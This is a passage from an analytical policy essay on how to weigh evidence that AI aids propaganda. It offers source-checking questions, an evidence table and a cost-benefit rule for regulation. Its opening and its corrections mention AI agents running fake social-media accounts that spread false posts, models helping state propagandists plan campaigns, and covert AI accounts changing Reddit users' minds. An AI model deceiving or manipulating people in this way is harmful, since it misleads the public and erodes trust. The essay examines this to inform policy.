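Some researchers expect this to change with AI agents, which can operate software and complete tasks on their own. Olejnik predicts that automated influence systems will become more widely available and warns that societies "may be in big trouble, soon". The forecast is based on tests without a real audience, but news from the following year supports part of it.

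In September 2026, the New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had run campaigns with hundreds of AI agents built on freely available Chinese models (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). The agents reportedly opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages with little human involvement. US officials and security researchers told the reporters that this made the campaigns faster and larger than people could easily achieve, but the article described the campaigns as crude.

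Agents clearly reduce the labour needed to produce propaganda. They could also increase its reach if they replace deleted accounts faster than platforms can remove them, or find people who are willing to talk. Neither requires a more persuasive model, so even someone who accepts the sceptics' argument about past campaigns should take this possibility seriously. The best early evidence would be how long agent-run accounts survive and how many real users answer them, compared with older bot networks. A count of agents or posts would not be enough to show that reach had increased.

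DiResta, who also distinguishes production from persuasion, begins with Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft their campaign doctrine and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. Such planning could make an operation better organised, but counting articles or running a persuasion experiment would not measure that effect. An operator trial could measure it if participants ran a whole campaign instead of writing a single article.

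### Six questions for any source

A policy writer can check most claims about AI and propaganda with six questions:

1. Which stage did the researchers measure: production, reach or persuasion? A count of posts is evidence about production only.
2. What was the baseline? AI may beat a blank page, a set of cards or an untrained volunteer without beating the tools a propagandist already has.
3. What did they assign at random? If it was the choice between AI and a human, the difference in results is probably due to AI. If they assigned only the voice or the prompt, the experiment can't show uplift.
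4. Were the operators and the audience real, and could the audience ignore the message?
5. How did the cases come to light? Companies publish the notable ones, and investigators catch the careless ones.
6. How old is the model? The International AI Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it misses the 2026 contest in which AI out-persuaded professional canvassers.

The answers determine what each kind of evidence is good for.

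| Kind of evidence | Can support the claim that... | Cannot support the claim that... |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | AI can do a task, at or below a stated cost | Propagandists gain from it, or that anyone reads the result |
| Simulated audience | A message or moderation rule is worth testing on people | Real opinions would move by a given amount |
| Persuasion experiment with forced exposure | AI persuades better or worse than a given human baseline | An operation would reach enough people for this to matter |
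| Field experiment | A message affects people who are free to ignore it | AI gives uplift, unless a comparison group got the best existing method |
| Red-team test | A model will help with a harmful request | The user couldn't have managed without it |
| Operator trial | AI adds a measured amount to the work of similar people | A state with its own media and account networks gains as much |
| Interviews with operators | Operators use AI for certain tasks, for reasons they can explain | AI makes them more productive by a given amount |
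| Before-and-after study | A real operation changed when it adopted AI | AI caused the whole change, unless a similar operation without AI stayed the same |
| Misuse report | Particular operators used a model for particular tasks | AI-assisted operations are common, rare, successful or unsuccessful in general |
| Measured spread of a campaign | The campaign drew a certain amount of attention | AI was responsible for that attention |
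| Count of incidents | Analysts found AI in a certain number of the cases they examined | All operations use AI at that rate, or benefit from it |

A report can combine kinds of evidence only if they fill one another's gaps. The contest with canvassers measured persuasion among people who had agreed to talk, and the Wisconsin text campaign measured how many voters answer. Together they give a rough estimate of the number of people persuaded. Additional demonstrations, by contrast, add no evidence about real readers.

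### Two sentences corrected

The EEAS writes that AI is "increasingly supercharging FIMI operations, making them cheaper and easier to scale". FIMI is the EU's abbreviation for foreign information manipulation and interference. The evidence is a count of incidents, which concerns production. It has no baseline for cost and no random assignment. The operators were real, but few real users engaged with much of their AI material, and the cases come from a selective sample. A more accurate version would be:

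The EEAS found AI in 147 of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025, up from 41 the year before. AI probably made some of the material in these incidents cheaper to produce, but the counts do not measure cost, and much of the material drew little engagement.

Tadepalli errs in the other direction with the heading "there's no evidence of AI persuasion in the wild". The election results and response rates cited under it come from real campaigns, but nobody assigned AI at random, and the foreign operations used models from 2024 or earlier. There is also a counterexample. The covert Reddit accounts changed some posters' minds on a public forum, although those posters had invited people to challenge their views. The heading could instead say:

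> As of November 2026, nobody has shown that AI persuasion decided an election or moved public opinion by several points. Covert AI accounts have changed some minds on one Reddit forum. An effect of a fraction of a point would be too small for election polls to detect.

Neither correction settles how dangerous AI is. But each is specific enough for new evidence to prove it wrong, which isn't true of "supercharging".

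### When a government can act on weak evidence

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations, so each government has to decide how much evidence a given measure needs. An inexpensive measure that would be useful anyway needs much less evidence than an expensive one that would be useful only if AI's uplift is large.

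As a rule, a measure is worth taking when:

Chance of large uplift × benefit if large + chance of small uplift × benefit if small > cost

| Invented measure | Cost | Benefit if uplift is large | Benefit if uplift is small | Worth taking if the chance of large uplift is... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for fake accounts | $10 million | $60 million | $15 million | Any value |
| Restricting a class of AI models | $100 million | $300 million | $5 million | Above 32% |
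| A label that doesn't change how people respond | $5 million | $2 million | $2 million | Never |

A government that put the chance of large uplift at 50% would take the first two measures. If the lack of visible effects then lowered its estimate to 24%, as in the earlier example, it would keep the monitoring and drop the restriction.

The EEAS's proposals resemble the monitoring row. It wants the EU to use sanctions, law enforcement and platform regulation against the intermediaries, proxies and service providers that keep operations running. If these measures work, they will also work against human-written propaganda, so their value doesn't depend on how much AI adds, but whether they work needs separate evidence. Labels on AI-generated text are closer to the last row, because Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling a message did not make it less persuasive, and a covert operator would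 leave the label off.

Waiting for published research also has a drawback for governments, because operators will usually have replaced the models it covers by the time it appears. Goldstein and colleagues surveyed readers in December 2021 and published in 2024, when GPT-3 was already obsolete. DCWeekly adopted AI in September 2023, and the study of it appeared in 2025. The delay matters most before an election, because the vote can't be rerun.

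Still, waiting can be the better choice for an expensive measure. At a 50% chance of large uplift, the restriction in the table has an expected net benefit of $52.5 million. If a study could first establish whether the uplift was large, the government would pay for the restriction only if it was, and the expected net benefit would rise to $100 million. Waiting would be better as long as the study and the harm done in the meantime together cost less than $47.5 million. No single study would settle the question completely, but the operator trial outlined earlier would cost only about $100,000 in wages.

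Some decisions are also easier to undo than others. A government can stop funding a monitoring team, but a company can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. That is a reason to test such models for manipulation before release, when the results can still affect the decision to release them. It is a weaker reason to block a release, since propagandists already have capable open models and blocking one would also affect legitimate users. The International AI Safety Report warns that limits on manipulation would probably curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications.

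Any restriction that a government adopts on weak evidence should therefore have an end date and a stated condition for renewal. A restriction on agent-run campaigns could be renewed only if their accounts survive longer, or draw more replies from real users, than those of older bot networks. Platforms have the data needed to check this, so a sensible first step would be to require them to share it with researchers. This rule would cost little and be easy to repeal, and it would help investigators find fake accounts whether or not AI runs them.
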